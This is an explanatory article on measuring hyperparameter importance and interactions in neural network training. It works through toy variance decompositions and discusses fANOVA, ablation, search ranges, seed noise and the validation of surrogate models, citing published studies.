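# Hyperparameter importance and interaction analysis in deep learning

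## What hyperparameter importance and interaction mean

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, a large set of internal numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. Hyperparameters are the settings that the developer fixes before or during training and that the network does not learn from the data. They include the number of layers, the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment (the batch size), and the size of each adjustment (the learning rate). Hyperparameter importance analysis takes the scores of many training runs with different settings and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each hyperparameter and how much from combinations of them.

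Training can't simply choose the hyperparameters as well. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, give the example of a penalty on large parameter values, which developers add to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. If the training procedure set the penalty's strength using the same measure it uses for the parameters, it would choose the weakest penalty available whatever the data, because any penalty makes the result worse on that measure. So developers judge hyperparameters by a different measure, usually the network's score on validation data, which it has not trained on. The choice of hyperparameters can matter a lot. Franceschi and colleagues report that an automatic search over the hyperparameters of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, raised its win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%.

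A configuration is one choice of values for all the hyperparameters, and the search space is the set of configurations under consideration. In *Which Hyperparameters Matter?*, Aung, Shin and colleagues (2026) set up a typical small search space for an image classifier with eight hyperparameters. These include the learning rate (0.001 or 0.0001), the batch size (16 or 64) and the activation function, a simple nonlinear function that each unit of the network applies to its input. The activation function has three options and the other seven hyperparameters have two each, which makes 3 × 128 = 384 configurations.

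Scoring any one configuration requires training a network. Franceschi and colleagues report that training one standard image network from scratch takes more than two hours on a cloud machine. At that rate, 384 runs would take about a month, and with a few more hyperparameters, or a few more values of each, running every configuration becomes impractical. The usual solution is a surrogate model, a statistical model that is fitted to completed runs, takes little compute to run, and predicts the scores of untried configurations.

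### The four-run example

Two hyperparameters with two values each are enough to show what importance and interaction are. This table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for the same network trained four times, once for each combination of batch size and learning rate.

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Large batch | 80 | 88 | 84 |
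| Average | 85 | 79 | 82 |

The averages along the edges are marginal performances. A value's marginal performance is its average score over all values of the other hyperparameters. It is 85 for the low learning rate and 79 for the high one, and 80 for the small batch and 84 for the large one. The mean of all four runs is 82.

A main effect is the part of performance that depends on one hyperparameter alone, after averaging over the others. Here it is the distance of each marginal from the mean. The low learning rate is worth +3 points and the high one −3; the small batch is worth −2 and the large one +2. If that were the whole story, the run with a small batch and a low learning rate would score 82 + 3 − 2 = 83. It scored 90. The missing 7 points are the interaction, the part of performance that depends on the combination and is not the sum of the separate effects. The same subtraction works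 for every run:

| Run | Accuracy | Mean | Learning rate | Batch size | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch, low rate | 90 | 82 | +3 | −2 | +7 |
| Small batch, high rate | 70 | 82 | −3 | −2 | −7 |
| Large batch, low rate | 80 | 82 | +3 | +2 | −7 |
| Large batch, high rate | 88 | 82 | −3 | +2 | +7 |

The importance of each effect is its share of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For the four accuracies, the variance is (64 + 144 + 4 + 36) / 4 = 62. Squaring the entries in each of the last three columns and averaging them gives 9 for the learning rate, 4 for the batch size and 49 for the interaction. These add up to exactly 62 because every combination occurs once, so the products of different columns cancel out. The learning rate alone therefore explains 9/62 of the variance, or 14.5%. The batch size alone explains 6.5%, and their interaction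 explains 79%.

A developer who looks only at the single settings sees that the learning rate ranks first, with 14.5%, and that the low learning rate and the large batch have the better marginals. Combining those two values gives a score of 80, the second-worst in the table. The ranking is arithmetically correct but leads to a bad choice because the learning rate's effect depends on the batch size. Raising the learning rate lowers the score by 20 points with a small batch and increases it by 8 with a large one. The marginals average these effects to a loss of 6 points, which is wrong for both batch sizes.

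A second invented table has the same marginals but no interaction: 83 and 77 for the small batch, 87 and 81 for the large. The variance is now only 13, of which the learning rate explains 69% and the batch size 31%. Combining the learning rate and batch size with the best marginals now gives the best run, 87. A developer therefore can't tell from the marginals alone whether the hyperparameters interact.

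The difference also affects how people can tune. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) points out that without any interactions, simple hill climbing could tune every hyperparameter individually. In the four-run example, that procedure can get stuck. A developer who starts with a large batch and a high learning rate gets 88. Changing only the learning rate gives 80 and changing only the batch size gives 70, so 88 looks like the best result, but changing both gives 90.

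The 79% belongs to the two hyperparameters jointly. Aung and colleagues make the general point that when hyperparameters interact, variance shares don't give unique credit to each one; dividing the joint part requires an extra rule, such as the Shapley value from game theory. Noise is a more practical concern. Training involves random choices, so two runs with the same configuration usually end at somewhat different scores. With only one run per configuration, the calculation can't distinguish a true interaction from a lucky run. The example assumes there is no such noise.

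### From Sobol' to functional ANOVA

The four-run example divides the variance of a quantity among all subsets of the factors on a finite grid. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) traces this method, the analysis of variance, to Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923. Hoeffding generalised it to functions of continuous variables in 1948.

The modern form, variance-based sensitivity analysis, owes most to the Russian mathematician I. M. Sobol'. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990, English translation 1993), he proved a theorem on splitting a function into parts that depend on one variable, two variables, and so on. He also proposed a way to estimate the function's sensitivity to any group of variables from random samples. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), he called the indices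 themselves "more or less evident" and saw the breakthrough in the method of computing them, which needs only values of the function. That suits neural networks, because nobody has a formula that gives accuracy from the learning rate, and the only way to find out is to train the network. However, each random sample takes three evaluations, and each evaluation of a network is a training run. This later made it appealing to run the calculation on a surrogate model.

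Sobol' warned that ranking variables by their individual shares is not enough when those shares sum to much less than 1. He illustrated this with a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If each element alone explains little and the pair explains a lot, compounds containing both are probably responsible for the effect. The warning applies to the four-run example, where the individual shares sum to 21%.

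As a remedy, he offered the total index, which adds to a variable's own share every interaction it takes part in. In the four-run example, the total is 93.5% for the learning rate and 85.5% for the batch size. Both totals include the 79% from the interaction between the two, so they add up to more than 100% and can't be read as parts of a whole. Developers can use them to judge whether a setting can be fixed and left alone. The batch size is a poor candidate because its total is 85.5%, even though its own share is only 6.5%.

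Around 2010, researchers usually tuned neural networks by hand or by grid search, which tries every combination of a few values per hyperparameter. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that randomly drawn configurations do better. For small networks on eight image data sets, 8 random trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials. Their explanation was that only a few hyperparameters matter on any given problem. If only one of two hyperparameters has any effect, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it, three times each, while nine random trials test nine values.

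They checked the explanation by fitting a surrogate model to the runs and measuring how quickly its predictions changed with each of seven hyperparameters. Depending on the data set, between one and four of the seven made a real difference. The learning rate always did, but which others mattered varied. The number of hidden units (the network's internal computing units) mattered on one data set, a penalty on large weights on two more, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate on yet another. This is good evidence against using one fixed grid for every data set. It is a rougher measure of importance, because the networks were tiny by present standards and a sensitivity score per hyperparameter doesn't separate a setting's own effect from its interactions with other settings, which account for most of the effect in the four-run example.

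Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014) introduced that separation in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*. Their method, functional ANOVA or fANOVA, fits a surrogate model to the runs an optimiser has already logged and splits the variance of its predictions into main effects and interactions. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for analysing completed tuning runs.

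### What a best configuration leaves out

In 2014 automatic optimisers were performing very well, in several cases better than human experts, but Hutter and colleagues objected that someone who relied on one blindly learned little beyond a good configuration. They wanted to know how important each hyperparameter is, how its values affect performance, which interactions matter, and how the answers change with the data set. The common manual method varies one hyperparameter at a time around a chosen configuration, so it shows the effect of each only while all the others stay fixed. Hutter and colleagues wanted the marginal performance, which describes a hyperparameter's effect across all values of the others.

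In one test case, Hutter and colleagues applied fANOVA to a program that finds topics in collections of text, using a complete grid of 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 configurations of its three hyperparameters. fANOVA attributed 65% of the variation in the quality score to the batch size alone, and large batches were consistently better. Another 18% came from an interaction between the batch size and the forgetting rate, which controls how quickly the program forgets old information. The forgetting rate mattered much more with small batches than with large ones. A developer who had only run an optimiser would have one good triple of values, but would not have learned from it that the forgetting rate needs care mainly when memory or speed forces a small batch. Hutter and colleagues also used the full grid to check the surrogate model. They fitted it to 100 of the 288 points, and its marginals were close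 to the true ones.

Their best example is SPEAR, a program that solves large logic problems. One of its hyperparameters decides which variable to work on next, and its developer had no idea which of the 20 options would suit problems from software verification. The marginals showed that taking variables in the order of their creation was clearly best, while the reverse order was among the worst. The developer then realised that the encoding of these problems creates the important variables first. An optimiser might well have picked the same option, but a single best configuration would not have shown the contrast with the reverse order, which pointed to the reason.

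*ExaTune* (Dick and Lonsway, 2026) quantifies the gap between finding a good configuration and knowing the search space. Dick and Lonsway evaluated every point of eight grids, 285,080 configurations in all, and computed importances and interaction strengths with the same arithmetic as in the four-run example. They then ran four standard optimisers for 100 trials each on seven of the grids. The optimisers tried between 0.09% and 2.1% of the configurations, yet on average their best scores were only 0.001 to 0.002 below the true best. Dick and Lonsway conclude that such searches miss the interactions and sudden drops in performance that the full grid reveals.

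That claim seems too strong for the interactions. It rests on how little of the grid the optimisers visited, and the topic-model test suggests that a surrogate model can recover a good deal from a sample, although that sample was a random third of a small grid, not the 1% that an optimiser visited. Complete grids are not a general solution anyway. Dick and Lonsway put the practical limit at about six hyperparameters and consider the approach suited to classical models, not to deep learning. That leaves the developer of a neural network with either a very coarse grid, like that of Aung and colleagues, where most hyperparameters had only two values, or a surrogate model fitted to as many runs as the available compute allows.

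## Choosing the question, the ranges and the performance measure

Before computing importances from a coarse grid or a surrogate model, the developer has to choose which question to ask, which ranges to cover and which outcome to measure. Each choice can change the ranking of the hyperparameters.

### Four questions behind one word

Researchers use "importance" for the answers to four different questions.

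| Question | Family of methods | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What moves the score anywhere in the search space? | Variance-based sensitivity analysis, such as fANOVA | The ranges and their scales |
| What separates good configurations from the best? | Local importance | The ranges, their scales and the cut-off for "good" |
| What produced this gain over the default? | Ablation | The default and the tuned configuration |
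| What is worth tuning? | Tunability | The default and the ranges |

In the four-run example, three correct measures of the learning rate's importance give very different results. Suppose the default is a large batch with a low learning rate, which scores 80, and an optimiser finds the run with a small batch and the same learning rate, which scores 90. The whole 10-point gain came from the batch size, so the learning rate's contribution in an ablation is zero. But keeping the large batch and raising only the learning rate would have given a score of 88, so tuning the learning rate was worth 8 points. Its share of the variance is 14.5%.

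Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSHAP*, found the same kind of disagreement in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In an ablation comparing a tuned configuration with a default, they attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. But when they measured how much could be gained by tuning each hyperparameter, the learning rate and the momentum (which carries part of each adjustment over into the next) were equally important and partly redundant. Although the optimiser had tuned the learning rate, tuning the momentum would have brought a similar improvement, so someone who read only the ablation could easily conclude, wrongly, that momentum doesn't matter.

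A hyperparameter can also have a large effect on the score yet contribute nothing to an improvement over the default configuration, because its default value is already good. Theodorakopoulos, Stahl and Lindauer (2024), in *Hyperparameter Importance Analysis for Multi-Objective AutoML*, applied fANOVA and ablation to the same runs of an image classifier. The learning rate had much higher importance under fANOVA than under ablation. They advise considering the default configuration when interpreting any ablation.

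Hyperparameter importance can also change when the analysis is restricted to good configurations. In *PED-ANOVA*, Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023) analysed an image classification benchmark with twelve hyperparameters, including whether to use TrivialAugment, which randomly alters the training images. In an ordinary fANOVA over the whole space, TrivialAugment accounted for 0% of the summed main effects, while the choice of one operation inside the network accounted for 65%. They then used their own method to measure what separates the top 1% of configurations from the rest of the top 10%. TrivialAugment ranked first with 28%, and the operation fell to 5.5%. Part of this change comes from their method's different formula. But the same formula gave TrivialAugment only 4% when they measured what gets a configuration into the top 10%, so most of its rise comes from the change of question.

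Papers also use the word "local" in different senses. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) uses it for varying one hyperparameter while the others keep their values from the best configuration found. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues call ablation local because its path crosses only a small part of the search space. Watanabe and colleagues use the word only for importance computed entirely inside a chosen region, which is the meaning in the table above.

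### How the ranges change the answer

Suppose the developer in the four-run example also tries a very high learning rate, and training fails with either batch size, giving 10% accuracy both times.

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate | Very high learning rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 90 | 70 | 10 | 56.7 |
| Large batch | 80 | 88 | 10 | 59.3 |
| Average | 85 | 79 | 10 | 58 |

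The arithmetic is the same as before, but the variance rises from 62 to 1,193 and the shares look completely different.

| Share of the variance | Four runs | Six runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 14.5% | 97.0% |
| Batch size | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| Interaction | 79.0% | 2.8% |

In the original four runs, the small batch is still 10 points better at the low learning rate and 18 points worse at the high one. The interaction is still sizeable in absolute terms, with a variance of 34 instead of 49, but the total variance it is divided by has grown nineteenfold.

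The learning rate's 97% share correctly describes what moves the score across the whole space, because the worst possible mistake is to pick a learning rate that breaks training. But the figure is useless to a developer who already knows to avoid that value, and it can do harm. The batch size's total index, which includes the interaction, is now only 3%, so a developer might fix the batch size without testing it, and could lose 18 points at the high learning rate. Leaving out the two failed runs restores the original shares. Methods that cap bad scores or analyse only the top-scoring configurations are meant to do something similar in larger spaces.

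The number of values matters too, even when none of them breaks training. Wever and colleagues constructed a case with two hyperparameters that contribute equally to the best score. The first has two values and the second has m + 1. Each has exactly one correct value, which adds 1 point to the score regardless of the other hyperparameter's setting, so the best score is 2 and the two do not interact.

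If a hyperparameter has its correct value with probability p, the variance of its contribution is p(1 − p). When every value is equally likely, p is 1/2 for the first hyperparameter, so its variance is 1/4. For the second, p is 1/(m + 1) and the variance is m/(m + 1)², which is 0.09 with ten values (m = 9). The first hyperparameter then gets 74% of the total variance and the second gets 26%, although both are worth 1 point. Adding more wrong values to the second hyperparameter would lower its share further.

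This ranking is arguably backwards for a developer deciding how to allocate trials, because guessing the right value out of ten is harder than guessing it out of two. The tunability of each hyperparameter is 1 point if the default has both values wrong, and 0 if the default is already the best configuration. The variances are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the default.

### Linear and logarithmic ranges

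For a continuous hyperparameter, the scale of the range has the same role as the number of values in the constructed case. Standard fANOVA treats all points of the range as equally likely, so the scale determines how much weight each part of the range gets. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues varied the learning rate of a small image classifier from 0.0001 to 0.1. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives each factor of ten a third of the range. On a linear scale, 90% of the range would lie above 0.01 and less than 1% below 0.001.

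The choice of scale can change the shares greatly, even when the network and the end points of the range stay the same. Suppose that learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01 add 1 point to the score and others add nothing, and that a second, unrelated hyperparameter has two values, one of which also adds 1 point. On the logarithmic scale, the learning rate falls in the good range a third of the time, so its variance is 0.22 and its share is 47%. On the linear scale, it falls there only 9% of the time, so its variance is 0.08 and its share is 25%.

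A logarithmic scale makes sense when ratios matter more than differences, so that going from 0.001 to 0.002 is about as big a step as going from 0.01 to 0.02. Learning rates and penalties on large weights usually behave this way. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues also used a logarithmic scale for the number of units per layer (8 to 256), but a linear one for the number of layers, which ranged only from 1 to 5.

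The choice of range affects the results, so the developer needs a reason for it. Earlier runs are probably the best guide. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* used experiments from OpenML, a public archive of machine learning results, to estimate which values of each hyperparameter tend to work well. A range that covers those values and a modest margin around them leaves out settings that no experienced developer would try. However, earlier runs used older data sets and networks, and a new network may work best outside the familiar range.

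If the best configurations cluster at one end of a range, the range may be too narrow. In *Leveraging AutoML for Sustainable Deep Learning*, Hennig and Lindauer (2026) allowed between 2 and 32 bits for the fractional part of the numbers that pass between a network's layers. For one of their networks, three of the four best trade-offs between accuracy and energy used 31 or 32 bits. Going beyond 32 bits would make little sense here, but if a learning rate showed the same pattern, the developer would need a wider range and more runs. With a surrogate model, the developer can narrow a range and recompute the shares without training anything. If the ranking changes, as it does between the six-run and four-run tables, the developer should report both results with their ranges.

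### Which outcome to measure

A developer may care about outcomes other than accuracy, such as training time. Suppose every small-batch run in the four-run example takes 60 minutes and every large-batch run takes 20. Batch size then explains all the variance in training time but only 6.5% of the variance in accuracy.

Hennig and Lindauer found a real case of this in deep shift networks, which save energy by replacing multiplications in some layers with bit shifts. They tuned a 20-layer image classifier for its loss (here, the share of images it got wrong) and the estimated carbon emissions from running the trained network, and applied fANOVA to each. Shift depth, the number of layers converted to bit shifts, was the most important hyperparameter for loss. Among the hyperparameters specific to shift networks, the numbers of bits used for the values passing between layers mattered most for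 emissions. The choice between two ways of training the shifts mattered little for either outcome.

These importances don't show which values are good. Hennig and Lindauer had expected that converting more layers would save more energy, and the default converted all 20. The best trade-offs converted only one or three layers. One of them had a loss of 12%, compared with 35% for the default, and slightly lower emissions. Since shift depth, the number of converted layers, ranged from 0 to 20, much of its importance probably comes from depths that no good configuration used.

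More strangely, the learning rate mattered for emissions, although a trained network no longer uses it. To check this, Hennig and Lindauer drew 100 random learning rates and kept every other hyperparameter at its default. Emissions averaged 0.00106 kg of CO₂ equivalent, with a standard deviation of 0.00156. When they measured the default learning rate 100 times, the average was 0.00076 and the standard deviation 0.00006. Measurement noise is therefore too small to explain the spread, but they offer no mechanism for it. Emissions can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests a few extremely high values. The learning rate's importance for emissions may depend on a few runs, much as its 97% in the six-run example depends on two.

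Choosing the outcome also means choosing how long to train before measuring it. Hennig and Lindauer deliberately stopped training before their networks had fully converged, so their importances for loss describe an early stage of training. This may not matter much, since *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* found that fANOVA importances were mostly stable across training budgets, with a slight decline for batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). However, those networks were for tabular data, and a developer working with other networks would have to check this again.

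When two outcomes matter at once, the developer can analyse each separately or combine them. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues developed a method for combining them:

1. Rescale each outcome so that the lowest value in the runs is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Find the configurations on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other configuration beats on one outcome without being worse on the other, and derive a set of weightings from them.
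3. For each weighting, compute a combined score for every run, w × error + (1 − w) × time, where w is the weight on error.
4. Fit a surrogate model to the combined scores and apply fANOVA to it.

The result is a curve for each hyperparameter that shows how its importance changes as the weight moves from one outcome to the other. They tried this on three small problems, with 1,000 random configurations for each, pairing error with training time, energy use or a measure of unfairness between racial groups. When only training time counted, the number of units per layer had an importance of about 0.4, which fell as error gained weight. Analysing error and training time separately would have shown about as much as the curves. But in the fairness problem, a version of the method based on ablation found that the learning rate contributed noticeably at some intermediate weightings but not at either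 extreme, so separate analyses would have missed it.

The combined score can hide the importance of a hyperparameter. Suppose a larger network lowers the rescaled error by 0.4 and raises the rescaled time by 0.4. With equal weights the two changes cancel, so network size gets an importance of zero even though it determines the trade-off between error and time. A developer therefore needs the two separate analyses as well as the curve between them. Rescaling also brings back the problem of ranges, because one extremely slow run pushes all the other times towards 0 and makes time count for less in the combined score.

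In *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026) used these shifts in importance during the search. Their optimiser changes the weighting every ten trials. After an initial phase, it mostly searches only the hyperparameters that account for about 80% of the predicted gain at the current weighting, and keeps the others fixed. On hyperparameter tuning problems, this improved the quality of the final set of trade-offs by 62%. They chose the main test problems because different hyperparameters mattered for different trade-offs, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. However, they report that the optimiser also performs well on 20 randomly chosen problems.

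## Collecting training runs and checking the surrogate model

Once the developer has settled the question, the hyperparameter ranges and the outcome to measure, they need scores from training runs. These can come from a full grid, a random sample of the search space, or the log of an optimiser that has already tuned the network. Using the log takes the least additional compute, but its runs cover the space least evenly.

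### Grids, random samples and optimiser logs

A full grid needs no surrogate model, because the calculation averages only real scores, but it takes a lot of computing time even for small models. Dick and Lonsway used their ExaTune software to produce eight complete grids on a computing cluster. The fastest took 23 minutes for 4,862 configurations, and the slowest took almost 56 hours for 112,320. The grids covered support vector machines, random forests, boosted trees, ridge regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers, but no neural networks. Most of these models train quickly on small tables of data. At two hours per run, roughly what a standard image network needs, the largest grid would occupy one machine for more than 25 years.

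All this computing did very little to help find a good configuration, since the 100-trial searches fell only 0.0011 to 0.0022 short of the best score on average. Even these gaps may be partly luck, because the top score in a grid is the highest of up to 112,320 scores, most of them somewhat noisy, and so probably overstates how good that configuration is.

In the grid for predicting gestational diabetes, the best configuration sits on a narrow ridge beside a sudden drop in performance. Dick and Lonsway show that 200 trials of random search and Bayesian optimisation revealed neither the ridge nor the drop. Their claim that the searches missed interactions has less support, because they report no interaction strengths and did not fit a surrogate to the optimisers' trials to see how much it could recover. They have published the grids, so someone else could run that test.

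A random sample covers each part of the search space in proportion to its size, and the developer can stop whenever the budget runs out. Evaluating the sample can still take a lot of computing. In *Hyperparameter Importance of Quantum Neural Networks Across Small Datasets*, Moussa, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) drew 1,000 random configurations for each of seven data sets. They studied quantum neural networks, which are circuits for a quantum computer with adjustable parameters that are fitted to data. Simulating and scoring one configuration took 262 minutes on average, so the 7,000 configurations add up to about three and a half years of computing.

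Random sampling also spends most of its runs on mediocre configurations. *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (Moosbauer, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of tuning a neural network on 15 data sets. The best network from random search had an average error of 22.6%, compared with 19.4% for Bayesian optimisation.

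Most developers use an optimiser because of that difference, so its log is usually the data they have. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate to the runs so far, picks a configuration whose predicted score is either high or very uncertain, trains it, and refits the surrogate. Using the log requires no extra training runs, but as the search goes on, more and more of the logged runs come from regions that already looked good.

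### What an uneven log does to the averages

Suppose the optimiser in the four-run example had never tried the small batch with the high learning rate, the run that scored 70. The surrogate would have to predict that score from the other three runs. Raising the learning rate added 8 points with a large batch, so a surrogate that only adds up separate effects would predict 90 + 8 = 98.

| Share of the variance | All four runs | Three runs and a prediction |
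|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 14.5% | 39% |
| Batch size | 6.5% | 61% |
| Interaction | 79% | 0% |

The interaction has disappeared, and the high learning rate now has the better marginal, 93 against 85. A more flexible surrogate might be less inaccurate, but its prediction would still be a guess.

*Hyperparameter importance* depends on the surrogate's guesses about poorly explored regions because a marginal averages over the whole search space. The average gives these regions the same weight as well-explored ones (*Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, 2021), so bad predictions there can obscure an effect that the surrogate has captured well elsewhere.

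Moosbauer and colleagues compared marginals estimated from a Bayesian optimiser's runs with marginals estimated from the same number of random runs. They used five mathematical test functions with two to six inputs, for which they could compute the true marginals. After a quarter of the budget, the error was 18% larger with the optimiser's runs, and by the end it was 67% larger. A longer optimiser log is therefore not a substitute for a random sample. In the neural network test, the gap was much smaller, about 16%. That test used a benchmark that predicts scores with a surrogate model instead of training networks, so the "true" marginals were also predictions.

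Their remedy is to alternate between trials that look for a better configuration and trials chosen to reduce uncertainty about the marginals as much as possible. On the test functions, this brought the final error to within 3% of random search. For the neural networks, they used a version that returns to pure optimisation once the marginals reach a set precision of ±1.5 points of accuracy. It reached that precision after about 12 trials instead of 23, but the best network's error was 19.9%, half a point worse than with ordinary optimisation. This seems worthwhile for anyone who plans the analysis before tuning. It can't improve an existing log, although the developer can always add some random runs to one.

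More data of the same kind won't fix the problem either. In *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting*, Koster and Sigrist (2026) studied tree-boosting, which builds a predictor from many small decision trees. They pooled the trials of several optimisers on 59 data sets, fitted a model that predicts the loss from the hyperparameters, and used it to compute importances. No small group of hyperparameters dominated, and for classification the largest importance was only 1.85 times the smallest. But they caution that the optimisers chose most of the configurations based on earlier results, so the importances describe the configurations that the searches explored rather than a uniform sample of the whole space.

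This could change the ranking a lot. If the optimisers learned within a few trials to avoid the worst learning rates, the pooled data contain few of them, and the learning rate looks less important than it would in a random sample. The six-run example showed the same effect in reverse. A developer might prefer importances for the region that a sensible search explores, but nobody has defined that region, and another optimiser would have explored a different one.

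### Noise from random seeds

The four-run example left out the noise in training. Much of this noise depends on the seed, a number that sets the network's random starting parameters and the order of the data. In a full grid with one run per configuration, the noise affects every comparison between runs, and most of those comparisons concern interactions.

A grid with five hyperparameters that have two values each and two that have three values each has 2⁵ × 3² = 288 configurations. Once the mean is fixed, 287 degrees of freedom, or independent comparisons, remain. The main effect of a hyperparameter with k values uses k − 1 of them, so the main effects use 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 in total. If the noise is independent between runs and has the same variance in every configuration, it contributes the same expected amount to each degree of freedom.

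| | Degrees of freedom | Share of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 9 | 3% |
| Interactions of two hyperparameters | 34 | 12% |
| Interactions of three or more | 244 | 85% |

About 97% of the noise variance thus appears as interaction. Suppose the hyperparameters don't interact, their main effects have a variance of 4, and the seed noise has a variance of 1, so scores typically vary by about a point from seed to seed. The analysis would then attribute about 19% of the variance to interactions that don't exist. The noise barely changes the main effects, because each marginal averages 96 or 144 runs and most of the noise cancels out.

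The developer can estimate the noise by training some configurations a second time with a new seed. The hyperparameters are unchanged, so they can't cause the difference between the two scores. Half the average squared difference over several such pairs estimates the noise variance. If it is 1 in the grid above, noise alone should produce an interaction variance of 278/288, or 0.97. A measured interaction variance of 1 would then be no evidence of interaction, but if it were 3, about 2 of that would remain unexplained by noise. Repeating 30 randomly chosen configurations gives a rough estimate and adds only a tenth to the number of training runs. The pairs should come from all over the space, since scores may vary more where training is close to failing.

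Published analyses often lack such repeats. Dick and Lonsway gave each configuration its own seed and one score, averaged over five ways of splitting the data into training and test parts. Averaging reduces the noise, but nobody can separate the remaining noise from a real interaction. Koster and Sigrist used one fixed seed for all training. They repeated every search with 20 seeds, but those changed only the optimisers' random choices. Fixing the training seed makes the scores reproducible, but they still depend on luck because a different seed might favour different configurations.

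### Random forests and Gaussian processes

When the runs don't form a full grid, the usual surrogates are random forests and Gaussian processes.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the search space with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the learning rate is below 0.003, until each piece contains only a few runs. For every configuration in a piece, the tree predicts the average score of those runs. The trees differ because each one uses a random selection of the runs. Forests handle categories and sudden drops in performance well, and their structure makes the marginals fast to compute. Their main weakness here is that every prediction is an average of observed scores, so if the log contains no failed runs, the forest will not predict failure anywhere.

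A Gaussian process assumes that the closer two configurations are, the more similar their scores will be. It predicts a smooth curve or surface through or near the observed scores, and its uncertainty estimate grows with distance from the observed configurations. Moosbauer and colleagues used this uncertainty to draw confidence bands around the marginals, which at least show where the log has few or no runs. However, the smoothness assumption fits badly where a small increase in the learning rate makes training collapse. Computing time also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so going from 100 runs to 1,000 multiplies it by 1,000.

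Some indirect evidence favours forests. In Koster and Sigrist's comparison, SMAC, which uses a random forest as its surrogate, was the best optimiser on average. On regression tasks, an optimiser with a Gaussian process did worse than random search. Koster and Sigrist suggest that forests better handle a mixture of discrete and continuous hyperparameters and losses that change abruptly. But the optimisers came from different software packages with different default settings, and an optimiser needs good predictions only near the best configurations. For importance analysis, it is safer to fit both kinds of surrogate and check them on the collected runs.

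### Checking the fit

The basic check is to hold back a tenth of the runs, fit the surrogate to the rest, and compare its predictions with the real scores of the held-back runs, repeating this for each tenth. Moussa and colleagues did this before computing any importances. They reported the typical size of the error, R² (the share of the variance in the scores that the predictions account for), and the rank correlation, which is 1 if the surrogate puts the runs in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. They discarded two of their seven data sets because R² was below 0.75. The table shows those two and, for comparison, two of the five they kept.

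| Data set | R² | Typical error (points of accuracy) | Rank correlation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-w | 0.87 | 4.4 | 0.93 | Kept |
| wilt | 0.79 | 5.2 | 0.80 | Kept |
| blood-transfusion | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.81 | Discarded |
| ilpd | 0.19 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Discarded |

The discarded surrogates had the smallest errors because scores on their data sets barely varied. The figures for ilpd imply a standard deviation of less than half a point, so a surrogate that predicted the same accuracy for every configuration would have been nearly as precise. With so little variance to divide among the hyperparameters, their shares could be mostly noise, so leaving ilpd out was clearly right. Blood-transfusion is a closer call, because its rank correlation was slightly higher than that of wilt, which was kept. Ranking by typical error alone would have put the ilpd and blood-transfusion surrogates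 first, and it would be impossible to tell from R² alone whether a surrogate was poor or the hyperparameters made little difference.

All three measures can look good even when the surrogate is useless for comparing the best runs. In the six-run example, a surrogate that predicts 10 for the two failed runs and 82 for the other four has an R² of 0.97 and a rank correlation of 0.84, but it gives no information about which of the four working configurations is best. The developer should therefore also compute the error and rank correlation on only the top-scoring runs, such as the best 10% or 20%, particularly if the question is about local importance.

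When the runs come from an optimiser's logs, most of those held back at random lie in the same crowded region as the runs used for fitting, so testing on them doesn't show how accurate the surrogate is in the rest of the space. A better test is to train a few dozen new configurations drawn at random from the whole space and see how well the surrogate predicts their results. The developer can then include those runs in the final fit.

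Wever and colleagues prove that if none of the surrogate's predictions is off by more than ε, a hyperparameter's Shapley value is off by at most 2ε, because a Shapley value averages differences between two predicted scores, each of which can be wrong by ε. So even if a surrogate is accurate to within 1 point everywhere, a contribution of 1.5 points could be entirely surrogate error. The guarantee is also weaker in practice than it looks, since ε is the largest error anywhere in the space, and cross-validation measures only a typical error near the existing runs.

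### How many runs a surrogate needs

The number of runs matters much more for interactions than for the largest main effects. Wever and colleagues tuned a neural network's hyperparameters with SMAC for about 6,000 evaluations and computed importances and interactions from SMAC's surrogate model at four points during tuning.

| Share of the budget | Evaluations | What the surrogate contained |
|---|---|---|
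| 1% | 60 | The number of layers already important; many large interactions |
| 5% | 300 | Smaller interactions as uncertainty fell |
| 25% | 1,500 | Batch size now important too; interactions temporarily larger again |
| 100% | 6,000 | Fewer and smaller interactions |

They interpreted the large early interactions as a sign of uncertainty rather than as properties of the network. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that the surrogate identified the most important hyperparameters early but needed many more evaluations to learn the interactions correctly. "Correctly" slightly overstates the result, because they compared the surrogate with its own later versions and not with a full grid. The runs also came from the optimiser SMAC, so even the final surrogate may be wrong about regions that SMAC rarely visited.

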